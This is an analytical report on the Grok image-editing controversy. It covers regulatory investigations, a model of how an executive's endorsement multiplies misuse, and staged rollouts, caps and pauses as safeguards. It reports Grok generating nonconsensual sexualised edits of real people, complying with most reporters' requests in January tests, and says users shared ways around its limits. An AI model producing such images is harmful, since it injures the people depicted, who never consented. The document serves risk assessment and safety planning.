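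In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, and to reassess it before any significant change to a service's design or operation. The assessment must cover who uses the service, how easily, quickly and widely content can spread on it, and how its business model and governance affect the risk. An owner's promotion of risky uses would fit fairly naturally under governance.

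Both laws have the same weakness, however. They require providers to reassess risks when they add a function or change the service, but not when an executive posts about it. The "edit image" button probably required a new assessment, but Musk's bikini picture a week later did not. If endorsement is to count, assessors have to consider it when they assess the feature, before they know what the executive will post.

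The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services with these extra EU duties at the end of August 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. An OpenAI launch as popular as the 2025 image generator could therefore require a risk assessment beforehand.

### The investigations, and where Musk's posts appear in them

The European Commission opened its case on Grok on 26 January 2026. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying them. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) lists the provisions at stake as Articles 34(1), 34(2), 35(1) and 42(2),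 the last of which concerns reporting. The Commission's announcement does not mention Musk. On 3 December Vergnolle still described the outcome as pending. She argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because it is either part of X's own service or a related system.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation two weeks before the Commission. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, Ofcom ruled on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this case, and then planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. The 14 October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography without age verification, but X fixed this flaw, which was not directly related to the Grok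 reports. Ofcom was still investigating whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content. It had issued no provisional finding and planned another update before the end of the year. Like the Commission, Ofcom does not mention Musk's posts.

Only the Canadian inquiry has produced a finding. On 11 June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that both companies had broken privacy law because they lacked valid consent from the people in the pictures and had launched without properly assessing the risks. He classed the complaint as well-founded but not resolved. The companies disagreed with his conclusions and refused to suspend Grok Imagine, but agreed to annual outside audits and regular monitoring. Musk's promotion was not part of the Commissioner's reasoning, which concerned consent and safeguards.

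The clearest reference to endorsement is in the complaint that the City of Baltimore (2026) filed on 24 March. The city reproduces the bikini picture and calls it a "public endorsement" of Grok's ability to make revealing edits of real people, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, quotes Virginia's claim that the companies marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity to push Grok to tens of millions of new users. That claim concerns advertising in general. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, the D.C. Attorney General likewise accuses X of having "encouraged and profited from" the images, without singling out Musk.

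Paris prosecutors told US authorities in March that the controversy might have been created deliberately to raise the value of X and xAI, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took charge of a wider inquiry into X in May, after Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation. The claim about X's value remains a suspicion, but if it proved correct, the surge in demand would have been the aim of the promotion, and a forecast of it would have been part of the business plan.

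The companies blame users for the misuse. SpaceXSI, as Musk's AI business is now called, told Rankin that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In January, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to Insurance Journal.

Regulators ask whether X and xAI assessed the risks of Grok, while Baltimore asks a court to consider what Musk encouraged people to do with it. Neither approach includes an estimate of how much an endorsement increases misuse. A court does not need one to treat the picture as evidence of the company's attitude, but an assessor who wants to know whether the safeguards will be sufficient needs at least a range.

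### Three promotion scenarios

The simplest way to add endorsement is to multiply the planned misuse load by two factors. Let v be the change in total requests, N × r, and s the change in the misuse share m. Harmful outputs per day are then

H = A₀ × v × s × c

where A₀ is the misuse load the company would otherwise expect and c is the compliance rate.

| Scenario | Total requests (v) | Misuse share (s) | Misuse load (v × s) |
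|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion by the company | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Ordinary promotion, such as an announcement or a harmless example | 1.5–5 | 0.2–1 | 1–5 |
| A leader demonstrates a borderline use | 2–14 | 1–4 | 2–56 |

These ranges are judgements based on uneven evidence. In the first row, word of mouth might double the use of a feature that nobody at the company promotes. Hostile press coverage could increase use much more, as it did for DeepNude.

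The second row is based on the harmless crazes. Daily use of Nano Banana nearly tripled within two weeks of launch, and Grok Imagine's output doubled in a day when xAI opened it to free users. Harmless newcomers may lower the share of requests that are misuse, but they don't reduce the number of bad requests, so the misuse load in this row never goes below its planned level.

The third row depends almost entirely on Grok, whose image output rose fourteenfold. The fourfold rise in misuse share assumes that sexualised images of women went from 10% of the total to the later 41%. Nobody has measured the earlier share, and Musk's post may explain only part of the surge, so the top figure of 56 is deliberately pessimistic. The bottom figure could also be too high. If the existing trend would have produced the whole surge anyway, the post had no effect and the multiplier should be 1.

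### A stress test

Suppose a company plans to launch an image editor and expects a million requests a day, of which 1%, or 10,000, will seek misuse. It decides in advance that it won't launch if it expects more than 500 harmful images a day. Its staff then calculate what would happen at the top of each range:

| Compliance rate | No promotion: 20,000 misuse requests a day | Ordinary promotion: 50,000 | Borderline demonstration: 560,000 |
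|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 50 | 560 |
| 1% | 200 | 500 | 5,600 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 56,000 |
| 90% | 18,000 | 45,000 | 504,000 |

The 1% row is close to OpenAI's test result for its 2026 image model, and the 90% row matches the former worker's estimate for Grok. The gap between those two rows is larger than the gap between the outer columns, so a company choosing between strong filters and a chief executive who doesn't endorse the feature should choose the filters.

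Before launch, the company can measure how well its filters work far more accurately than it can predict demand. The two versions of OpenAI's model had compliance rates of 1.09% and 1.41%, a difference of less than a third, while the high end of the third scenario is 28 times the low end. After testing, demand may well be more uncertain than filter performance.

The company can also work backwards from its limit. To stay at 500 harmful images a day, it needs a compliance rate of 2.5% or less without promotion, 1% or less with ordinary promotion and about 0.09% or less with a borderline demonstration. The scenario it chooses also determines how much testing it needs. If the true compliance rate is c, the chance that T independent test requests all fail to produce a forbidden image is

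(1 − c)^T

To keep that chance to at most 5% whenever c is above the target, the testers need about 120 requests without a failure for the first target, 300 for the second and 3,350 for the third. A test that is large enough for a quiet launch can therefore be more than 20 times too small for a launch with a risqué demonstration. The test requests would also have to resemble what people would ask for after seeing that demonstration.

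The endorsement multiplier changes the decision only if this editor's compliance rate is between 0.09% and 5%, which means its filters are decent but not excellent. Above that range, the editor exceeds the limit even at the planned 10,000 misuse requests a day, and below it, the editor stays within the limit in every scenario.

If the former worker's estimate is right, Grok falls well outside that range. A measured compliance rate of 90% would have been reason enough to delay the product, whatever Musk planned to post. The surge shows how much harm a company can do when it underestimates demand, but the case for modelling endorsement is strongest for products with much better safeguards than Grok's.

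### How far good filters make volume irrelevant

Some safety engineers might object that time spent forecasting demand would be better spent working on the filters. The table partly supports this objection, because at a compliance rate of 0.1% even the worst scenario produces 560 harmful images a day, while at 10% the launch with the lowest demand can produce 2,000.

Good filters matter even more on a public platform, because they leave fewer successful requests for other users to copy. In one version of the previous section's branching model, each request prompted an average of 0.93 others at a compliance rate of 90%, so only 7% of requests, or about 39,000 of the 560,000 in the third scenario, came from outside prompts such as Musk's posts. If copying falls in proportion to the compliance rate, cutting that rate to 1% would leave about 40,000 misuse requests a day. The filters would let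 through about 400 of these, compared with 5,600 in the table.

If copying was weaker, with each request prompting only half of another, outside prompts would account for 280,000 requests a day and about 2,800 harmful images would get through, still more than five times the company's limit. Good filters therefore greatly reduce the danger of high volume but don't eliminate it. The size of the reduction depends on the branching ratio, which nobody has measured for Grok.

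Percentages can also obscure how many people were harmed. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March 2026 that its new measures had roughly halved violations involving unwanted sexual content by Grok. The Commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had been halved. If a company halves the share of harmful requests its model fulfills while attempts rise tenfold, there are five times as many victims as before, assuming one image per victim. xAI could not give the Commissioner a breakdown of harmful images made in its separate app and website, because it had no reliable method for producing one.

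### Unpredictable surges and a single extreme case

The evidence on virality in the previous section suggests that nobody can forecast how far a single post will spread. A company does not need to know this in order to prepare, though. Suppose its staff think there is a 10% chance that the chief executive will demonstrate a borderline use and multiply the misuse load by 20, and a 90% chance of a quieter launch that multiplies it by 1.5. The expected multiplier is

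0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 3.35

An assessor who left out the demonstration because it was unlikely would miss 2 of the 3.35, or about 60% of the expected misuse. The 10% and the 20 are invented, and a real company's estimates might not be much more reliable.

The proposal's most serious weakness is that the top of the range comes from one case, which is well known because it was extreme. Testing the range on Grok proves nothing, since the numbers came from Grok. If a regulator put "56" into an official template, companies would soon treat it as a measurement, though it could be far too high for a private tool like ChatGPT and too low for a new product on which a risky use has barely begun.

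But leaving the term out amounts to assuming a multiplier of exactly 1, which even an ordinary promotion could easily exceed. The company can avoid choosing a number by calculating how large the multiplier would have to be to break its limit. With a compliance rate of 1%, the planned launch in the example produces 100 harmful images a day, so misuse would have to rise fivefold to reach the limit of 500. Ordinary promotion could cause that, so the company should improve its filters before launch. With a rate of 0.1%, misuse would have to rise fiftyfold, which happens only at the top of the most pessimistic scenario. Managers can reasonably disagree about whether to plan for that, but they would be debating a specific possibility instead of an unknown average multiplier.

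A company with several past launches can gradually replace such judgements with its own records. Until then, the Grok surge is better used in a stress test than as the basis for a central forecast, because a stress test requires only that such a surge could happen again.

### When the promoter runs the company

The company can decide how its chief executive demonstrates a feature, so it seems odd to treat the demonstration as something to forecast. If a demonstration would overwhelm the safeguards, the company can ask for a different one. In the example above, ruling out the borderline post cuts the expected multiplier from 3.35 to 1.5. That prevents as much expected harm as lowering the compliance rate from 1% to about 0.45%, and it requires no engineering.

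The objection is right about planned promotion. A better assessment would state which kinds of promotion its estimate covers, and staff would reassess the feature if the executive wanted to go further. This would also deal with the gap in the EU and UK rules, because the assessment would already specify what kind of post made it invalid. Staged rollouts raise the question of how such a condition could work between the stages of a launch.

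The condition should also cover posts after launch. X had been running its crisis protocol for three days when Musk shared the bikini picture on 31 December. If the company had agreed not to promote a feature during an emergency about that feature, sharing the picture would have broken that rule, and applying the rule would not have required a forecast. It is not publicly known whether Musk had heard about the protocol.

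Even if a company controls how one executive promotes a feature, it still needs forecasts. Celebrities, influencers and hostile journalists can start a surge without the company's permission, and a chief executive can post a joke without asking the safety team. A company should set conditions for the promotion it controls and estimate the effect of the rest.

Its assessors also need enough independence to enforce those conditions, which looks like the proposal's main practical weakness. According to the Washington Post investigation described earlier, X's safety staff repeatedly warned their superiors about illegal sexual images. An extra entry in a risk assessment would probably not have helped them. The people who choose what to assess can also leave out inconvenient risks, as Vergnolle argues X did with Grok. The company's lawyers might even prefer that nobody put a warning about the owner's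 posts in writing, since a city like Baltimore could use it as evidence that the company had foreseen the harm.

Outside scrutiny could change these incentives, but its strength varies. In the EU, platforms must send their risk reports to the Commission, which can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In the UK, Ofcom can fine platforms up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a service. But a platform doesn't have to submit its assessment unless Ofcom formally asks for it, so Ofcom may not read it until after the harm has happened. Canada's Privacy Commissioner has called for a new law that would include fines and the power to order companies to comply.

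X and xAI promised in their agreement with him to provide quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards work. If they reported the number of misuse attempts each day as well as the share they blocked, he could check whether the volume of misuse changed around the dates of Musk's posts.

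## How staged rollouts work and how they could respond to an endorsement

A forecast of misuse made before launch can be badly wrong, so many companies release a new feature to a few users first and correct the forecast as they go. This works well for catching bugs, but less well when misuse surges after the last check or on a platform where users copy each other.

### A percentage rollout, step by step

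Suppose a company wants to release an image editor to a million people. It gives every account a permanent random number from 1 to 100. On the first day, only accounts numbered 1 get the editor. Staff compare those 10,000 people with everyone else for a few days, looking at crashes, complaints and forbidden images. If the results are acceptable, they raise the limit to accounts numbered up to 5, then 20, 50 and 100. If not, they set the limit back to 0, which removes the editor from every account.

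App stores also offer staged rollouts. According to *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023), Apple releases an update over seven days on a fixed schedule, while Google lets developers set their own. Choosing the first users at random makes them resemble the rest. People who sought out an invitation, as Sora's first users did, may behave quite differently from those who come later.

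Small stages provide little information about rare harms. If the editor would produce 400 harmful images a day at full release, a 1% stage would produce about four. A count of four is consistent with a true average from about one to ten, so the projection for full release ranges from about 110 to 1,020 a day. A 5% stage would produce about 20, which narrows the projection to between about 240 and 620.

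Even these ranges are too narrow if a few people cause much of the harm. In Fontana and colleagues' data, nine of 839 users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. A random 5% sample of those users would have a 63% chance of including none of the nine.

### Sizing each stage with a harm budget

Most companies choose the size of each stage by rule of thumb. Li and colleagues propose calculating it instead. The company first sets a budget, which is the most harm it will accept over the whole rollout, and the highest probability it will accept of exceeding that budget. It then divides this probability among the stages. With five stages and an overall limit of 5%, each stage can carry a risk of about 1%.

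Before each stage, the company uses the earlier results to find the largest group that keeps the risk within that stage's share. If people without the editor produce no harmful images, the rule simplifies to finding the largest m for which

S + mh + z√(m²u² + mv) ≤ B

S is the harm so far, m is the number of users in the next stage, and h is the estimated harm per user. The square root accounts for uncertainty in h, which has standard error u, and for variation between individual users, which has variance v. For a 1% risk, z is about 2.33.

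Suppose each stage lasts a day, the budget is 300 harmful images, and a first group of 50,000 users produces 20, leaving 280. At that rate, 700,000 users would produce 280 images on average, but the rule allows only about 450,000 users because a rate estimated from 20 images is uncertain.

If those 450,000 users produce the expected 180 images, only 100 remain in the budget, and the next stage can include only about 190,000 people. The stages shrink even though the editor is no more dangerous than before. Li and colleagues designed their rule for business losses, which a feature can recover if it later performs well. A harmless cartoon does not cancel out a nonconsensual sexualised image, so a fixed budget will eventually run out. A company that wants to keep the editor open needs a daily limit as well.

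The rule also rests on three assumptions:

- One user's access doesn't affect what happens to other users.
- Results are independent between users and between stages.
- The feature's effects do not get worse from one stage to the next.

Li and colleagues tested the rule in 5,000 simulated rollouts for each of several kinds of data, with a 5% limit on the risk of exceeding the budget. The actual risk was about 1.2% even when the data had unusually many extreme values. When the feature's effects worsened at every stage, the risk exceeded the limit because the rule sized each group using results that were already too optimistic. A chief executive's post between two stages could cause the same problem within a day.

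The rule also stops at half of all users, where a comparison between people with and without the feature is most precise, so it doesn't cover the final step of releasing the feature to everyone.

### A surge after the last stage

Suppose the company sets a limit of 1,000 harmful images a day. The 5% stage produces 20 a day, which projects to 400 at full release. Even the top of the projected range, 620, is well below the limit, so the company opens the editor to everyone. A month later, its chief executive posts a borderline example. If misuse rises fourteenfold, as Grok's total image output did, and the filters work as well as before, the editor will produce 5,600 harmful images a day.

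The test accurately measured how people behaved before the post. If the executive had posted during the 5% stage, the same rise would have produced 280 images a day. The company would have stayed within its limit and learned that full release would exceed it.

Copying can cause a similar error without any endorsement. When only 5% of people have the editor, most of those who see a picture and want to imitate it can't. The branching ratio is then about a twentieth of its value at full release. The table shows how large the error could be if a company counts 20 harmful images a day in its 5% stage and multiplies by 20 to estimate the volume at full release, assuming everyone is equally likely to see the pictures.

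| Branching ratio at full release | Projected images a day | Actual images a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 780 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 1,920 |
| 0.93 | 400 | 5,450 |

For a public tool, the company could reduce this error by opening the editor to one country or community at a time, so that people who see each other's pictures get access together. This approach would lose some of the benefit of random selection, because countries differ.

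A small test group also doesn't limit who can be harmed. The 50,000 people in a 5% stage can edit a photograph of anyone. Fontana and colleagues classed about 23% of the people in the sexualised images as private individuals, but that share is uncertain because their model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time. The calculation by Li and colleagues adds up effects on people who have the feature. To measure harm to others, a company would have to count every image its test users make and accept complaints from people outside the test.

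### Caps and automatic pauses

Limiting the number of users does not limit how many requests each one makes, so a company could also cap total requests. Suppose the editor normally receives a million requests a day and produces 400 harmful images. A cap of 2.5 million requests a day would keep harmful images to 1,000 a day if the mix of requests stayed the same. But if requests rose fourteenfold, the cap would also block 11.5 million requests a day, most of them harmless.

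If the misuse share quadrupled at the same time, 2.5 million requests would produce 4,000 harmful images. A safe cap would then be 625,000 requests, which is less than the editor's normal traffic. It would make more sense to cap only risky requests, such as edits of photographs that somebody else posted, so that people could continue with harmless uses such as making cartoons of their own dogs.

An automatic pause responds to growth in attempted misuse instead of a fixed total. The company might suspend edits of other people's photographs whenever attempted misuse doubles, counting refused requests because they can reveal a surge that the filters are still blocking. A pause based on total requests would be much less useful, because it would also stop harmless crazes like the one for Ghibli portraits.

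The main drawback is false alarms. If the company counted only harmful images, a 5% stage that produced 20 a day would average less than one an hour. An hourly check would find at least twice that average about one hour in five by chance alone. At full release, with about 17 an hour, a chance doubling would happen roughly once a year. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent at both stages, because use varies with the time of day and some people send many requests in a row. A small stage therefore needs a daily check or a higher threshold.

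The Grok case suggests that noticing a surge is not enough. X had started its crisis protocol by 28 December but didn't restrict image generation until 8 January. An automatic pause would have helped mainly because nobody would have had to decide to act. The company would also need to choose in advance who can lift the pause, and that person should probably not be responsible for the product's growth.

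### Rules for a leader's posts

A company could forbid its leaders to promote a feature until it has passed a certain stage. The rule is easy to understand, takes little effort to adopt, and keeps endorsements from distorting the early measurements. But it wouldn't have prevented the 5,600 images in the example, because that post came after the last stage was complete. A ban that ends at full release can simply delay the surge until more people have access to the feature.

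A better approach is to treat the post as a separate stage. The company would hold access at 5%, let the executive post the demonstration, and wait several days before admitting more people. It would then enlarge the group only if the projected total was within its limit. If the executive later wanted to show a riskier use, the company would repeat the test at a small scale, or at least restore the tighter caps for a few days.

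This has drawbacks too. The executive would be advertising something that 95% of the audience can't use, which would annoy many of them and help competitors. The test would also underestimate copying, for the reason given above, so the company should leave a wide margin. And the rule can't bind outsiders such as Sophie Rain.

A rule against posting may not bind a company's owner, since xAI's small safety team could hardly have stopped Musk from posting. For a leader like him, an automatic cap that takes effect after the post is more realistic.

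### Reviewers and private drafts

Reviewers on call can handle a moderate surge. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 58% of the conversations that their automatic screening had flagged. If the same share of flagged images were harmful, 400 harmful images a day would mean about 690 flagged images, or 12 hours of work at one image a minute. A surge to 5,600 harmful images a day would mean about 9,700 flagged images, which would take about 20 people working eight-hour shifts. A company could arrange for that many reviewers in advance, but a surge on Grok's scale would need hundreds, as the earlier backlog calculations showed.

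The timing of the review matters as much as the number of reviewers. If the editor shows each picture only to the person who requested it until it passes a check, other users have nothing to copy. Fontana and colleagues recommend a check before publication that considers the whole conversation. Three quarters of their confirmed cases combined at least two kinds of edit, some of which would look innocent on their own.

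Private drafts do not prevent someone from making an abusive picture and sharing it elsewhere, and they slow down harmless users. If X had blocked every conversation that the researchers' screening flagged, it would have stopped 1,526 confirmed cases but also mistakenly blocked 1,117 others, about 2% of all image conversations. Human review could release those pictures, but only after a delay.

### Combining measures and withdrawing a feature

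None of these measures has to be enough on its own. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2022) presents a model of how false stories spread and applies it to 10.5 million tweets about the 2020 US election. It finds that common measures were unlikely to work well separately, but that a combination could reduce the spread substantially.

The branching model suggests a similar result for image requests, although they differ from retweets. Suppose every two harmful requests inspire one more on average, and the company can reduce outside prompts, copying and the compliance rate by 20% each. Reducing only outside prompts would cut harmful images by 20%, and reducing only copying would cut them by 17%. Reducing only the compliance rate would cut them by 33%, because it also leaves fewer images to copy. All three together would cut harmful images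 by 53%, so they could be easier to achieve than a single measure that halves the harm.

If its other safeguards are not enough, the company needs to be able to reverse the rollout. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what AI developers can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, from restricting some users or uses to shutting the model down. It recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, prepare an incident plan and a team to carry it out, and have customers accept in advance that access may change. The paper is about much more severe dangers than image abuse, but a company that can cut access to an image editor from 100% of users to 5% within minutes has a useful defence against a surge in misuse that it failed to predict.

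All this slows launches. Four stages of three days each would take 12 days, and Li and colleagues note that such delays add up for companies that release thousands of features a year. The delay would be excessive for a new font, but it is easier to justify for a feature that can harm people who never agreed to use it.

### X's restrictions of January 2026

X reversed the order of a staged rollout by opening the feature to everyone and then restricting it. From 8 January, only paying subscribers could get images from the public Grok account. Conger and colleagues reported that this significantly reduced the number of images but gave no figure for the drop.

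AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the limits. If these were the paying users and they continued at the same rate, output would have fallen by roughly 78%, from the surge's average of 490,000 images a day to about 108,000, still three times the December level. The actual number could have been lower, because there were fewer pictures to copy, or higher, because some people may have subscribed to regain access.

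Based on the same share, if X had restricted Grok to paying users on 30 December and those users had made the same images anyway, the total for the next nine days would have been about 1 million instead of 4.4 million.

On 14 January, X announced a second set of restrictions. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block also applied to paying subscribers. X also stopped all users from generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal, through the account or in the Grok tab on X. Gizmodo called the announcement confusing because the rules depended on which route people used.

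The paywall and the block came six days apart, so daily counts could help separate their effects. A fall between 8 and 14 January would reflect the paywall and any natural decline in interest. A further sudden fall after 14 January would suggest that the block had an effect.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Fontana and colleagues later saw a similar pattern, with only 5% of their confirmed cases involving replacing someone's clothes with swimwear and 54% involving some other or broader change to a sexualised outfit. These findings are consistent with X having blocked the best-known request and left others open, although nobody has published a comparable breakdown for early January.

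SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, welcomed the new limits but objected that "protection is still being delivered after the abuse has already occurred". The objection fairly describes how X's approach differed from a staged rollout, in which the company would have imposed its tightest limits when it knew least about how people would behave.

### Why 3% cannot be compared with 65%

Between 19 February and 27 March, about 3% of the public image conversations that Fontana and colleagues examined produced a nonconsensual sexualised image. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had classed 65% of Grok's images as sexualised during the surge. The two studies measured different things, so their figures do not show that X's restrictions cut the problem by 95%.

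The Center's wide definition included any picture of a person in swimwear, even if that person had asked for it. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person, Grok had complied, and a human reviewer agreed. In 57 cases, users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves. The estimate is 3.05% with those cases and 2.94% without them.

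The users also differed, since the later study began six weeks after the paywall and everyone in it should have been a paying subscriber. Fontana and colleagues have no earlier data of their own and say they can't determine whether abuse rose, fell or stayed level.

The researchers could no longer retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of them. These missing images don't explain the low share, which would have been less than 6% even if all of them had been nonconsensual sexualised images.

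Some of the gap is probably a real improvement. If the share had been 3% all along, fewer than one in 20 of the sexualised images in early January would have been nonconsensual pictures of real people. That is hard to believe, because the great majority of the posts that tagged Grok around New Year were replies to someone else. But the size of the improvement is unknown, and estimating it would require applying one definition to images from both periods.

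The number of victims also depends on volume. Fontana and colleagues confirmed about 41 cases a day, which is a minimum because they saw only a sample of Grok's replies. At Grok's average of 35,000 images a day before the surge, 3% would be about 1,000 images a day. The cases continued throughout the five weeks. Their share was in the low single digits on most days and exceeded 6% on one day.

### The app and the website

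Conger and colleagues reported that the January restrictions on the Grok account did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. This gap was large because, by the figures given earlier, Grok Imagine produced about 300 times as many images a day that month as the public account did at its peak.

Nobody outside the company can count misuse there, but reporters could test the filters. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request when given the same or nearly identical prompts.

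| Period | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December – 8 January | Images posted by the Grok account | 65% sexualised |
| 14–16 January | Reporters' requests to the Grok chatbot | 82% fulfilled |
| 27–28 January | Reporters' requests to the Grok chatbot | 67% fulfilled |
| 19 February – 27 March | Public conversations in which Grok made an image | 3% produced a nonconsensual sexualised image |

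The reporters measured the compliance rate c, while the other two studies measured the share of published images or conversations. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. Grok may have been even less selective than these rates indicate, because it called a request inappropriate in only seven cases, and some of the other failures were error messages or pictures of the wrong person.

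The contrast with the public account shows why a company should apply a restriction everywhere people can use the same model. If misusers can switch to the app, the number of public images may fall partly because they have moved there, where nobody can count their images. The move still has some benefit, because strangers can't see a private picture and copy it.

### The paywall as protection and as revenue

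X defended the paywall as an "extra layer of protection", according to Gizmodo. The argument has some merit, because a paywall reduces the number of people with access and a payment record makes an abuser easier to identify.

Virginia argues the opposite in its lawsuit, claiming that the change did not stop the images but "simply made that generation profitable" (quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents by Lefkowitz (2026) that reached much the same conclusion.

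The later data support part of this criticism. The 839 users whose requests Fontana and colleagues confirmed should all have had paid accounts, so neither the price nor the loss of anonymity deterred them. It is unclear whether X earned much from such people, because it has not published how many users subscribed to make images. Its records could show how many new subscribers in the week after 8 January first used Grok to edit someone else's photograph.

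A paywall also gives the company a reason to keep offering the restricted feature, because a paid tier brings in revenue even if some customers use it for abuse, whereas a cap or a pause costs the company money for as long as it lasts. A company that wants to use payment as a safeguard should measure misuse among subscribers separately and be prepared to close the feature to them too.

### Reports from later in 2026

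Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. In its complaint of 23 November, Virginia alleges that users openly shared ways to get around Grok's limits and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. It also accuses X of misleading the public in January about what the new restrictions did. The case is unresolved, and AsiaOne notes that the lawsuits rely heavily on press investigations.

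SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, replied that it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making abusive images. Lawsuits may deter some of the heaviest misusers, but they are too slow to help during a surge that peaks within days.

Other people want limits that the company can't later relax. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing over sexualised images that Grok made of her. She wants the court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into the product, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company has filed its defence.

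An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law rather than better enforcement of the rules it already had. Under a ban, a company can't roll out an undressing feature in stages as it would an ordinary feature. The company would still need staged rollouts for general image editors, because they can produce the same pictures when their filters fail.
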